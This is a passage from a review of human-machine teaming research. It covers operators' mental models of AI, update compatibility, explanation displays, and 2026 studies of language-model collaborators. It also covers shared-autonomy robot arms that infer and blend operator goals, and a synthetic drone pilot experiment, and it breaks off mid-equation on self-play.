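Johnson and colleagues use a robot that fetches a can of soda to explain capacity. An interdependence analysis breaks such a job into steps, rates each party as the performer of each step and as a helper, and works out what the design must provide. With invented ratings for one robot and one person, it might look like this:

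| Step | Robot alone | Person's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the refrigerator | Reliable | Unnecessary | Nothing extra |
| Open the door | Unable | Essential | A signal that the robot is waiting at the door |
| Choose the right can | Usually right | Would reduce errors | A picture of the chosen can, and a way to pick another |
| Carry the can back | Reliable if the battery lasts | Could finish the job | An expected arrival time and an early warning of low charge |

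The door is a hard dependency and the can is a soft one. A designer who only divided up the work would let the robot choose the can, since it usually chooses correctly, and would have no reason to show anyone the picture. The person would then discover a mistake only when the wrong drink arrived.

Each solution can create a new dependency. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. The picture of the can helps only if somebody looks at it, so complacency becomes a risk. The analysis also depends on the designer's ratings. If the robot confuses cola with beer more often than its designer thinks, the most important row of the table will be wrong.

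Johnson's team used the method when it won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled simulated disaster-response robots. The win shows that the method is practical, but one win isn't enough to tell how much was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill.

### Scoring the machine's side

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers watch people work, interview them, give them questionnaires, record their actions and eye movements, or have them sort cards and draw maps of how concepts connect. All these methods can miss beliefs that the researcher didn't think to ask about. Asking about a belief can also change it. For example, asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make the operator more suspicious of it.

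*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected unusually detailed accounts of what teammates were thinking. In 25 pairs, one person described a route on a map and the other tried to draw it. The pairs paused three times to say what they thought was going on. Afterwards, they labelled each of 2,987 actions with their own reasoning, their partner's intent and the team's goal. People may tidy up their reasoning in hindsight, though they could check their memories against recordings from the session.

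If a robot stores its beliefs as logical statements, a researcher can print them out, but a neural network spreads what it has learned across millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a sentence such as "the operator will search sector A". In 2022 Andrews and colleagues found no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. One robotics project had reported benefits from a shared mental model, but the robots shared it with each other, and nobody had elicited the person's model. Another had asked people to rate how well they and a virtual character understood each other, which measures only the people's impressions.

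When a machine's behaviour is fixed, the accuracy of the operator's mental model is a better measure than its similarity to the machine's. For example, a programmer may have written a rule that makes a drone hover when it loses its signal. An operator who thinks the drone is hovering because it has sighted something has misunderstood how the software works.

Today's language models can fill in any questionnaire, but a fluent answer may not match what the model does next. A better test is to count how often each side correctly predicts the other's next action. If the operator predicts 18 of the drone's next 20 moves and the software predicts 11 of the operator's, averaging the two scores would hide that only the operator understands the other side. Chen and colleagues gave six language models a test of this kind. Labels describing people's thinking helped the models predict what people would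 do next, but the models were still poor at inferring that thinking themselves.

### Learning where an AI errs

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and his colleagues studied an especially useful part of an operator's mental model, knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong. People inspected objects on a simulated production line and decided each time whether to accept an AI's advice. They did better when the AI's errors followed a simple and consistent pattern. Two equally accurate systems can therefore lead to different team performance, because people can learn to work around one system's errors and not the other's.

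That knowledge can become a liability when the software changes, as the group showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Suppose the drone's software labels 100 patches of moor and gets 80 right, and all 20 errors are in bracken. The operator knows this, so they check the bracken by hand and accept the other 80 labels. If accepting a correct label earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses four and checking by hand earns nothing, the team scores 80.

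An update then raises the software's accuracy to 90%. It now labels 18 of the 20 bracken patches correctly, but it mislabels eight heather patches that it used to get right. The operator still checks the bracken and accepts everything else, including the eight wrong labels along with 72 correct ones. The score is 72 − (4 × 8) = 40, half the score with the less accurate software.

Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of an update as

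*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Here *C* is 72/80, or 0.9. An update that fixed ten of the bracken errors and introduced no new ones would have the same 90% accuracy and a *C* of 1. The team's score would stay at 80, and could rise once the operator learned which bracken labels to trust. Developers can encourage such updates by penalizing new errors during training on cases the old version got right, though this usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. In the group's experiments, teams did worse after an incompatible update even though the AI had become more accurate.

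The production line made errors easy to learn because each object had only a few visible features and participants found out at once whether they had been right. People who use AI agents on their own files get less feedback. In a proposal for a 2027 workshop on mental models of AI, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. The agent may be able to read them, and the programmer could send passwords to another company without noticing.

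### Mixed crews and human crews

*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble et al., 2022) compared three-person all-human teams with teams in which AI agents took one or two of the places. The teams played NeoCITIES, an emergency-response game in which they had to allocate scarce resources before time ran out. In both kinds of team, members gradually developed a shared understanding, and communication sped this up. The mixed teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their shared goals explicitly.

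The similarity between members' mental models was also less consistent in the mixed teams. People felt they shared less understanding with the agents than with other people, and they trusted the agents less when no other person was on the team. These findings suggest that people cannot rely on an agent to pick up the unspoken part of teamwork, at least not the agents of 2022, before today's conversational models were widely used.

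### Explanations and displays

An obvious remedy for operators' poor models of a machine is to show them more information about it. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme for doing this that matches the levels of situation awareness. A display can show what the machine is doing, then why, and then the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested this scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Operators chose between two plans that an agent recommended for a group of uncrewed vehicles. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked information that the operator had. Operators chose better when they saw more of the agent's reasoning and predictions, and their workload and response time did not increase.

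Other results on explanations are less encouraging. Schadd and colleagues (2022) studied teams that could reassign tasks during a mission. When the agents explained why they were asking for a task or turning one down, people formed more accurate mental models of them, but the teams performed no better. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which contributes to automation bias. The army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' trial understood the situation better without explanations of each change in automation.

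An explanation seems to help when the operator can compare it with their own knowledge and the comparison could change a decision. The operators in Mercado's study could see that the agent had not considered a commander's order and choose the other plan. Knowing more about a partner's skills does not improve the team's score if the operator would have divided the tasks the same way without that knowledge.

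A display can also show the work itself. The National Academies suggest letting team members call up what a colleague is looking at and how that colleague interprets it, with filters to avoid overwhelming them. Recent experiments with language models support the simplest version, in which both sides can see the same workspace.

### Conversational partners in 2026

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with the language model GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to build it from a set of 24, many of them alike. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the other half. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

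Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly, but neither group became more accurate over four puzzles, even though the same four pieces recurred. In earlier studies of human pairs, people compensated for not seeing each other's work by talking more. In this study, pairs without the shared view used about as many words as the others and made fewer attempts to clarify or correct. When one worker asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it could not see and moved on to the next instruction. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when the same piece appeared in the next puzzle.

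People did most of the adapting. They started referring to pieces by identification numbers, as the model did, but the model kept using long descriptions after people had switched to short ones. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Their comparison with human pairs also relies on older studies. A newer model might remember the rotation, but it still could not see a board that nobody had shown it.

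Adding more partners brings its own costs. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two simulated people. In some sessions, the team first wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. It also chose which actions would need a particular member's approval. Scores run from 0 to 1, and those in the last column are the unstructured scores plus the gains that Kotalwar and colleagues report:

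| Team | No added structure | Shared record and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.71 | – |
| AI and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AI and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| AI, data analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without structure, the largest team exchanged the most messages and did worst. Structure added 0.13 to its score, a clearer gain than for the smaller teams. The score of 0.76 is not clearly better than the AI's score of 0.71 when working alone, because the AI's score has a standard error of 0.05.

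The same language model played every part, so the simulated experts had different instructions but no knowledge that the agent lacked. The experiment therefore tests the burden of coordination fairly, but it poorly represents what people contribute. A real archaeologist might recognise that a column of dates used the wrong calendar, which could make a difference far larger than 0.05.

The teams in that experiment wrote their record once and could not revise it, but real projects change. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a November paper from Microsoft Research, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed two research teams for several months and also examined their own group's work with AI agents. All three groups kept written goals, plans or records, and the two that had deliberately built their work around agents stored them where the agents could read them. Access to the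 same information was not enough to keep everyone's understanding aligned in any of the three groups.

In the scientific team, an agent asked structured questions before it began an analysis, and three colleagues each gave a different answer to one question. The disagreement was useful because it came out before the agent had written any code. Disagreement also helped human teams in business simulations, where teams that argued through their differences developed more similar mental models, while building on one another's ideas had no significant effect. But in the scientific team, much of the discussion that settled such questions never reached the agent, and colleagues often handed on code without the reasons behind it.

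Members of the second team realigned their understanding at regular meetings, but it diverged again between meetings. Agents made this worse by producing more work than anyone could keep up with. In the researchers' own project, written goals went out of date while agents continued to follow them. The reasons for the project's changes in direction were somewhere in the transcripts of 186 meetings.

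Lindley and colleagues say these groups lacked "coordination continuity", a workable basis for acting together that lasts as the work changes. They recommend recording with each goal or plan whether it is still current, who has accepted it and whether anyone has checked the evidence. An agent could then see that Tuesday's plan had lapsed before acting on it on Friday. This is sensible but untested, and somebody has to keep these records up to date, which people neglected to do with the goals. Giving agents more to read is unlikely to be enough. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which files of background context made coding agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

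### The case against teammates

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued against treating robots as teammates, because robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of a teammate. They thought people would distrust and reject a robot that failed to meet those expectations, and advised designers to look for other ways of organising people and robots that make use of their differences.

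On scales like Sheridan and Verplank's, more automation means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, who prefers "supertools" to teammates, argues that the two are separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to shoot, without having to negotiate goals with the camera.

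There is some evidence that a humanlike appearance misleads people. Andrews and colleagues describe work in which giving an agent a face and body led people to expect humanlike behaviour from it. But treating a machine purely as an instrument also causes problems. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people made less effort to clear up misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI. A more humanlike design made them more willing to clear these up.

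Supporters of the team approach do not claim that machines are equal partners. Klein and colleagues thought agents might eventually join a team the way a young child or a novice can, taking words too literally and anticipating poorly. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) insist that only people can be held responsible for the consequences. They argue for teamwork on practical grounds. A colleague who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a menace in fast-moving work, and they expect the same of such a machine, which Woods calls "strong silent automation".

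Both camps want machines whose workings people can see, predict and direct, and would reject the Nagoya autopilot for the same reasons. They differ over whether a machine should also form expectations about its operator and act on them. Shneiderman's approach is safer where a wrong guess about the operator would do more harm than no guess, and the team approach is more useful where the right action depends on what the operator is about to do. A single drone may need both approaches. Its battery rule should work the same way every time so that the operator can learn it, but its choice of sector should depend on where the operator will search.

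## Robots that infer what the operator wants, from the 2010s

Roboticists also need to anticipate the operator when they build arms that people steer by hand. A joystick usually has fewer axes than the arm has ways to move, so even picking up a cup can be slow and tiring. In shared autonomy, the operator's commands and the machine's assistance jointly control the robot, usually after the machine has inferred the operator's goal. Such assistance goes back at least to 1963, when Raymond Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Most early systems were given the goal in advance or chose from a few fixed paths. But an arm that helps a disabled person at a cluttered table has to infer which object the person wants.

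### Inferring the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, based this inference on Bayes's rule:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely each goal was before the operator moved. P(movement | goal) requires a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that people move fairly efficiently, so the probability of a path falls exponentially as its penalty rises. In a simple version, the penalty is the path's length, and the evidence against a goal is the size of the detour the operator seems to be making if they are heading there.

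Suppose a robot hand starts 30 cm from a cup and 50 cm from a bottle, and both are equally likely targets. The operator moves the hand 10 cm, which leaves it 27 cm from the cup and 41 cm from the bottle. If a path becomes less likely by a factor of *e* for every 5 cm of detour, the probabilities are:

| Goal | Direct route | Route through the hand's position | Detour | *e*^(−detour/5) | Probability |
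|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 30 cm | 37 cm | 7 cm | 0.25 | 23% |
| Bottle | 50 cm | 51 cm | 1 cm | 0.82 | 77% |

Software that picked the nearest object would choose the cup. In data from eight people steering a real robot arm, the method that considered the starting point identified the right object for much more of the movement than the nearest-object rule did. The target was always the farther of two objects, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that the rule would still have done worse without it.

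The assumption that people move efficiently toward their goal is only approximately true. Some participants moved one joint at a time, which looks like a detour whatever the goal. When two objects were almost in line, a small deviation made the software rate the farther one as the more likely goal.

The robot's own help can also distort the inference. If the software treats every movement of the arm as evidence of what the operator wants, it will include movements it caused itself and become more confident in its first guess. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell avoided this feedback in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) by using only the operator's commands as evidence.

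### Blending two commands

Once the software has a goal, it must combine its own command with the operator's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that many existing forms of assistance amount to a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − α)*u*_H + α*u*_R

Here *u*_H is the operator's command, *u*_R is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.6 and the operator pushes fully right (+1), but the robot wrongly infers a goal to the left and commands −1. The arm moves at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, away from the target. The operator can't correct this by pushing harder because the joystick is already at its limit.

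One remedy is to make α depend on the software's confidence. With two possible goals, α could be the difference between their probabilities. The operator is still pushing right in each row of this table:

| Probability the software gives the left goal | α | Movement of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.6 |

This works well while the software is unsure, but when it is 90% sure of the wrong goal, the arm moves away from the target three times as fast as it did with the fixed α. The operator can recover if the software keeps learning from the joystick. Suppose each further push to the right is three times as likely if the target is on the right than if it is on the left. The odds in favour of the left goal fall from 9:1 to 3:1 after one push, which stops the arm, and to 1:1 after two, which gives the operator full control.

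Recovery is harder in systems that measure confidence by the hand's distance from the predicted object, because α rises as the arm moves toward the wrong object. The operator's goal may also be missing from the software's list. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 100%, so the software can assign a high probability to a goal that fits poorly if the others fit worse.

In a 2012 experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how a robot's wrong guesses affect the time it takes to complete a task with its help. Eight students used arm movements to steer a robot toward one of two objects. Timid assistance never took full control, while aggressive assistance took over once its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers told the robot the right object in some trials and made its first guess wrong in others. Every participant was faster with aggressive assistance when the object was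 hard to reach and the guess was right, but timid assistance was much faster when the guess was wrong. They estimated that aggressive assistance saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

When the software guessed wrong, participants fought it much as the first officer fought the autopilot at Nagoya, but their resistance lowered the software's confidence, which gave them back control.

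Blending the operator's command with the robot's can fail even when both are sensible. If the operator steers right around a vase and the robot steers left, averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into it. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues attribute such failures to combining two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting movement.

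### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending also gives little help early in a movement, when the software has little evidence about the goal. Javdani and colleagues found this in a task where people steered a fork toward one of several pieces of food. A system that waited for a confident prediction of the goal started helping after 29.4 seconds on average and helped for only 31% of the time.

Their alternative, which they introduced in the 2015 paper, treats the goal as a hidden fact. The software doesn't commit to one goal, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all of them:

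*Q*(*a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) *Q_g*(*a*)

Here *b*(*g*) is the current probability of goal *g*, and *Q_g*(*a*) is the cost of finishing the task if *g* is the goal and the robot takes action *a* now. Suppose two pieces of food lie 40 cm ahead of the fork, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right. If the cost is the distance left to travel in centimetres, the robot's options compare as follows:

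| Robot's next move | Left to travel if the goal is left | Left to travel if the goal is right | Expected, at 50% left | Expected, at 90% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| 10 cm straight ahead | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| 10 cm toward the left piece | 34.7 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

At 50% the best move is straight ahead, which helps with either goal, while at 90% it is toward the left piece. The researchers also added a penalty for deviating from the operator's command, because earlier work suggested that people like to stay in control.

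Solving this problem exactly would take too long, so the software assumes that it will learn the goal after its next step. It therefore never makes a movement just to find out what the operator wants. The assumption does little harm with a joystick, which constantly supplies new evidence, but it would work poorly with an operator who gives one command and then waits.

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used the new method and a blending system to pick up three objects. The new method was faster and needed less joystick input. Even so, participants tended to prefer blending, though the tendency was not statistically significant. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), with 4 meaning no preference. One participant who recognised the gain in speed still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, participants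 preferred the new method.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, by Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), combines blending with an average over goals. The system, developed at Amazon, infers the goal from joystick movements and an eye tracker, then measures its uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *b*(*g*) ln *b*(*g*) / ln *n*

When all the goals are equally likely, *H* is 1 and the arm follows the operator. As *H* falls, the system pulls the arm more strongly toward the likely goals. If one of six goals has a probability of 90% and the others have 2% each, *H* is about 0.27.

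Twenty participants used this controller and two older ones to pick items from a crowded container. They took 4.4 seconds per item with the new controller and 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with the older ones. The faster of the older controllers was given the target but helped only when the hand was close to it, so much of the new controller's advantage probably came from helping sooner. The study did not include an unassisted joystick for comparison. The method can also still make confident mistakes, because entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether they are right. A 90% probability for the wrong item gives the same *H* of 0.27.

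### Keeping options open

All these methods need a set of possible goals. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, proposed helping people without inferring a goal at all. Their assistant tries to increase the operator's empowerment, a measure of how much the operator's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the most information that a person's choice of actions can carry about the resulting state:

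*E* = max *I*(actions; future state)

The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If someone's actions can reliably take them to any one of *n* different states, their empowerment is log₂ *n* bits. Suppose a chair blocks a corridor, and a wheelchair user can reach only two rooms. Without guessing which room the person wants, a robot can help by moving the chair, which might bring eight rooms within reach and raise empowerment from one bit to three.

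Empowerment is hard to calculate exactly for continuous movement, so Du and colleagues used a substitute based on how widely the outcomes of random actions spread. They tested it with people landing a simulated spacecraft. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) developed a way to learn a related measure from experience and applied it to larger simulated problems, including a cooperative cooking game.

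This approach keeps a robot from confidently pursuing the wrong goal, but empowerment counts a person's options without considering how useful they are, so access to a broom cupboard counts as much as access to a bathroom. Finishing a task also often means giving up options, as when a person pours the last of the milk into one of two cups, and an assistant that only preserves options has no reason to help pour. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found that, in simulations with more than one person, an assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. Keeping options open therefore makes most sense early in a task or for clearing obstacles, and goal inference becomes more useful once the operator has begun to commit to a goal.

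### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, have made robots less restricted to a fixed list of goals. The models can suggest plausible goals for a scene the designer never saw and use common sense to choose between them. If an operator moves a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot, a robot that judges by distance alone may choose the laptop because it is closer, although the pot is a much more likely place for pasta.

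Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) used that example in *CASPER* to explain their system for a mobile robot with two arms. While the operator steers, one model lists possible actions and another picks the most likely. The software queries the second model several times and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The operator accepts or rejects the offer with a key, and if the operator accepts, the robot completes that step alone. This arrangement corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

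Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER for three multi-step, household-style tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% when steering unaided, and their average time fell from 256 to 219 seconds. An assistant that often guesses wrong can evidently be worse than no assistant, since two older inference methods succeeded in only 40% and 45% of trials, even though CASPER chose the type of action and these methods had to choose only the object.

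Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, started with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Such models often fail when the scene differs from their training. SAPS lets the model run until the operator touches the controls, then combines the two commands in one of three ways: an equal blend, a complete takeover by the operator, or a blend that depends on how far the two agree. Fourteen able-bodied people tried it in simulation, and 13 of them on a real arm. The table shows how often they succeeded:

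| | Robot alone | Operator alone | Equal blend | Takeover | Agreement-based blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 75.0% |
| Real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 77.4% | 67.2% |

The equal blend was no better than unaided steering in simulation, probably because one task required operators to push against the model for a long time. With α at 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm stops. The agreement-based blend avoids this by setting

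α = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−6 cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two commands. When they are directly opposed, α is about 0.002 and the operator has almost complete control. When they are at right angles, α is 0.5, so the arm can still cut a corner and hit an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that SAPS can fail when the model is confidently wrong, since it has no estimate of the task's progress or of its own uncertainty.

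Success rates rose partly because unaided steering was hard for these participants, who had three minutes to practise and watched the real arm through a webcam. In a separate set of simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time without help and 92.6% to 97.4% with it. The expert was faster with SAPS, taking 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the list of goals change during the task. They used a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses and replaces them as the situation changes. A language model proposes goals such as "open the oven", and the software adjusts each goal's weight based on how well the operator's movements fit it. Once the oven is open, the model might propose putting food in it.

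The software stops collecting proposals when it estimates that a new one would have at least a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one. The estimate is one minus the share of proposals that have come up only once, so 20 proposals are just enough if exactly one of them hasn't been repeated. If the operator's movements match none of the goals, the robot stops helping. Otherwise it starts to help when one goal's probability passes 80%, with α at only 0.1. With that α, the arm in the earlier example of a wrong inference would still move right at +0.8.

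Twelve people compared this method with unaided steering, CASPER and SAPS, and 11 of them preferred it. With it, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as they did unaided, but they spent less of that time steering.

### Preferring control to a better score

Operators do not always like the system that gives them the best results. Javdani and colleagues' first study, with ten people, is one example. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some chose to keep more control even though this reduced performance.

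In a case study of SAPS, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and extensive robot-arm experience used the system at home through large joysticks and buttons. On the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with SAPS and succeeded just as often. But he rated his workload at 27.5 out of 100 when steering unaided and between 36.7 and 44.2 with the three forms of SAPS, and he ranked unaided steering first. He had no training with SAPS and did not know which method was running, so practice might have changed his mind.

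Task difficulty explains some of the variation. Dragan and Srinivasa noted that people preferred full autonomy for a complicated manoeuvre in one earlier study and manual control for grasping in another. In their own experiment, participants liked aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, but were divided on easy ones, perhaps because saving a few seconds was not worth the effort of watching the robot.

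People may also value an arm that moves as they expect, whether they or the robot is moving it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed an aggressive robot without realising that they were no longer in control. In Genua and colleagues' study, the new controller had an average autonomy of 0.68, compared with 0.23 for the one that knew the target, yet participants rated their sense of control almost the same, at 5.65 and 5.80 out of 7. Such ratings measure how well the robot's movements match the operator's wishes, but don't show whether the operator could stop the robot when it was wrong.

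For an assistive device, satisfying the operator's preferences is a legitimate goal in itself. A person who wants to feed themselves may care more about doing so than about finishing sooner. A designer who raises the level of assistance, α, until task time stops improving would overlook that preference, so the operator should be able to adjust it.

### Showing the operator what the robot has inferred

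An operator can correct a robot's wrong inference sooner if the robot reveals it, but a message on a screen is easy to miss. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that operators focused on a camera view overlooked notices that help was starting, which led to minor conflicts over control.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, use the arm's resistance to show which way the software thinks it should go. When confidence is low, the arm moves more sluggishly the further the operator's direction departs from the inferred one:

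resistance ∝ *d*₁ − *d*₂ cos θ

The base level *d*₁ is 2, and *d*₂ rises with confidence. Halfway to the confidence threshold, *d*₂ is 1, so the resistance is 1 when the operator moves in the inferred direction and 3 when they move directly against it. Above the threshold, the system actively guides the arm. The operator can notice the difference without a special controller because the arm itself responds more slowly.

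Twelve people used the method to pick up stationery, with either a game controller or a device that gives force feedback. In some trials they kept to one object, and in others they had to switch when they heard a sound, sometimes back and forth. Participants were faster with the guidance field than with ordinary blending or no assistance, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. Ordinary blending did not reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and increased it when people switched back and forth between objects. Ten of the 12 preferred the guidance field.

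These results suggest that operators benefit from knowing what the robot has inferred. But the guidance field also pushes the arm, and the experiment had no condition that showed the inference without adding force, so the benefit could have come from better communication or stronger assistance. Active guidance could also make it harder for operators to resist the robot when it is confident in a wrong inference.

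### When a rival runs the comparison

The researchers who developed each of these recent methods also ran its trial, choosing the tasks and setting up the competing systems. The studies by Fu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show how much these choices can affect the results. In the SAPS study, none of the 13 people who used the real arm ranked unaided steering first. In Fu and colleagues' study, eight of 12 ranked SAPS last, and some said it "often resisted their inputs". CASPER had beaten unaided steering in its own trial, but users in Fu and colleagues' trial complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

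Both comparisons may have been fair. Fu and colleagues ran CASPER with a different language model, on a tabletop arm rather than a mobile robot, and gave SAPS extra training for some of the tasks. But a method's developers know how to tune it, and they tend to choose problems it was designed to solve. An independent group would need to test all the methods on tasks that none of the developers had chosen.

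The samples are also small. If 11 of 12 people prefer a method, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would prefer it runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. That interval applies only to people like the participants. Fu and colleagues recruited from a university campus, and their participants averaged 22 years old. Nine of the 12 people who tried the guidance field had a background in robotics.

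Short trials cannot show whether operators stop checking an assistant after months of correct guesses, or how often a rare wrong guess would spill a hot drink. They also provide little evidence about disabled people, whom researchers often want these arms to help. The five recent studies of goal inference and blending report only one disabled participant, the man with quadriplegia, and he preferred to steer the arm himself.

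## Learned partners that fail to account for people, from the late 2010s

A robot arm that helps someone reach a cup only has to fit in with that person's plan. A machine with its own job in a team also has to work around its teammates' actions and give them information before they ask for it. Psychologists tested this in the 2010s with a synthetic pilot that ran on hand-built rules. Computer scientists then found a related weakness in agents that had learned by practising with copies of themselves.

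### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, used a simulated drone that needs three operators, who communicate by text. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the drone, and a photographer takes pictures of 11 or 12 targets in a 40-minute mission. At each target, the navigator should tell the pilot what is coming, the pilot and photographer should agree on a height and speed, and the photographer should then report whether the picture is good.

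The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a software pilot with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, using a computer model of human thinking called ACT-R. Cooke and colleagues recruited 70 people at Arizona State University and formed ten teams of each of three types, which flew five missions each. All the scores below are out of 1,000:

| Pilot | Team score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets |
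|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter with a script for exchanging information on time | 398 | 854 | 939 |
| Inexperienced participant | 249 | 765 | 866 |
| Software | 293 | 608 | 820 |

The teams with the software pilot did not score significantly better than the teams with a novice, and they were significantly less efficient at the targets. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal article on the experiment, reached the same conclusion. Only the teams with the experimenter improved over the five missions, and the teams with the software got worse.

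The software could fly, and had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software teammates, more than the experimenter scored with people. Technical problems may explain part of the drop to 608, since the software stopped responding in four missions and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices'.

Communication explains more of the difference between the synthetic and all-human teams. Members of the synthetic teams asked for information more often than they volunteered it, while the all-human teams did the opposite. The software could identify the information it needed but did not predict what its teammates would need. For example, if a photographer has to ask for a lower altitude when the drone is already over the target, the response comes too late for a good picture.

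The human members may have contributed to this. They had to use message templates because the software could not understand everything people might type. Expectations matter too. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 all-human teams that their pilot was synthetic. Those teams liked the pilot more, gave the pilot more suggestions and reported less workload in later missions.

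### Rigid coordination and failures

The researchers measured how regular a team's communication was by noting which members sent a message in each minute of a mission. They calculated determinism, the share of recurring moments that belong to a longer recurring sequence. Determinism was 52% in an example team with the software, 34% in one with a novice and 47% in one with the experimenter. The researchers described the teams with the software as rigid, those with a novice as unstable and those with the experimenter as in between, which they thought was best for adapting to surprises.

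Much of the regularity in the synthetic example came from minutes when nobody wrote anything. The measure records when people write but not what. Also, 47% is close to 52%. The teams with intermediate regularity also had an expert pilot, so the experiment can't show that the regularity itself helped them.

In a later experiment, a trained experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot while teams flew ten missions and faced display errors, failures of the pilot and a cyberattack. As they gained experience, teams overcame more of the display errors but fewer of the pilot's failures. They coped badly with the cyberattack, which came in the last mission. Teams that communicated more flexibly overcame more failures. In one poorly performing team, the navigator took no part in dealing with the pilot's failure.

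Language models have since removed the need for message templates, but that doesn't ensure that a machine will volunteer the right information at the right moment. If a machine learns its job without people, little in its training rewards doing so.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself and keeping whatever raises its score. This has produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but it is less suited to cooperation. In a simple example, two players each press button A or B without talking. They score 1 if they press the same button and 0 if they don't.

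Let *p* be the probability that an agent presses A. When it plays with a copy of itself, its expected score is

*S* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

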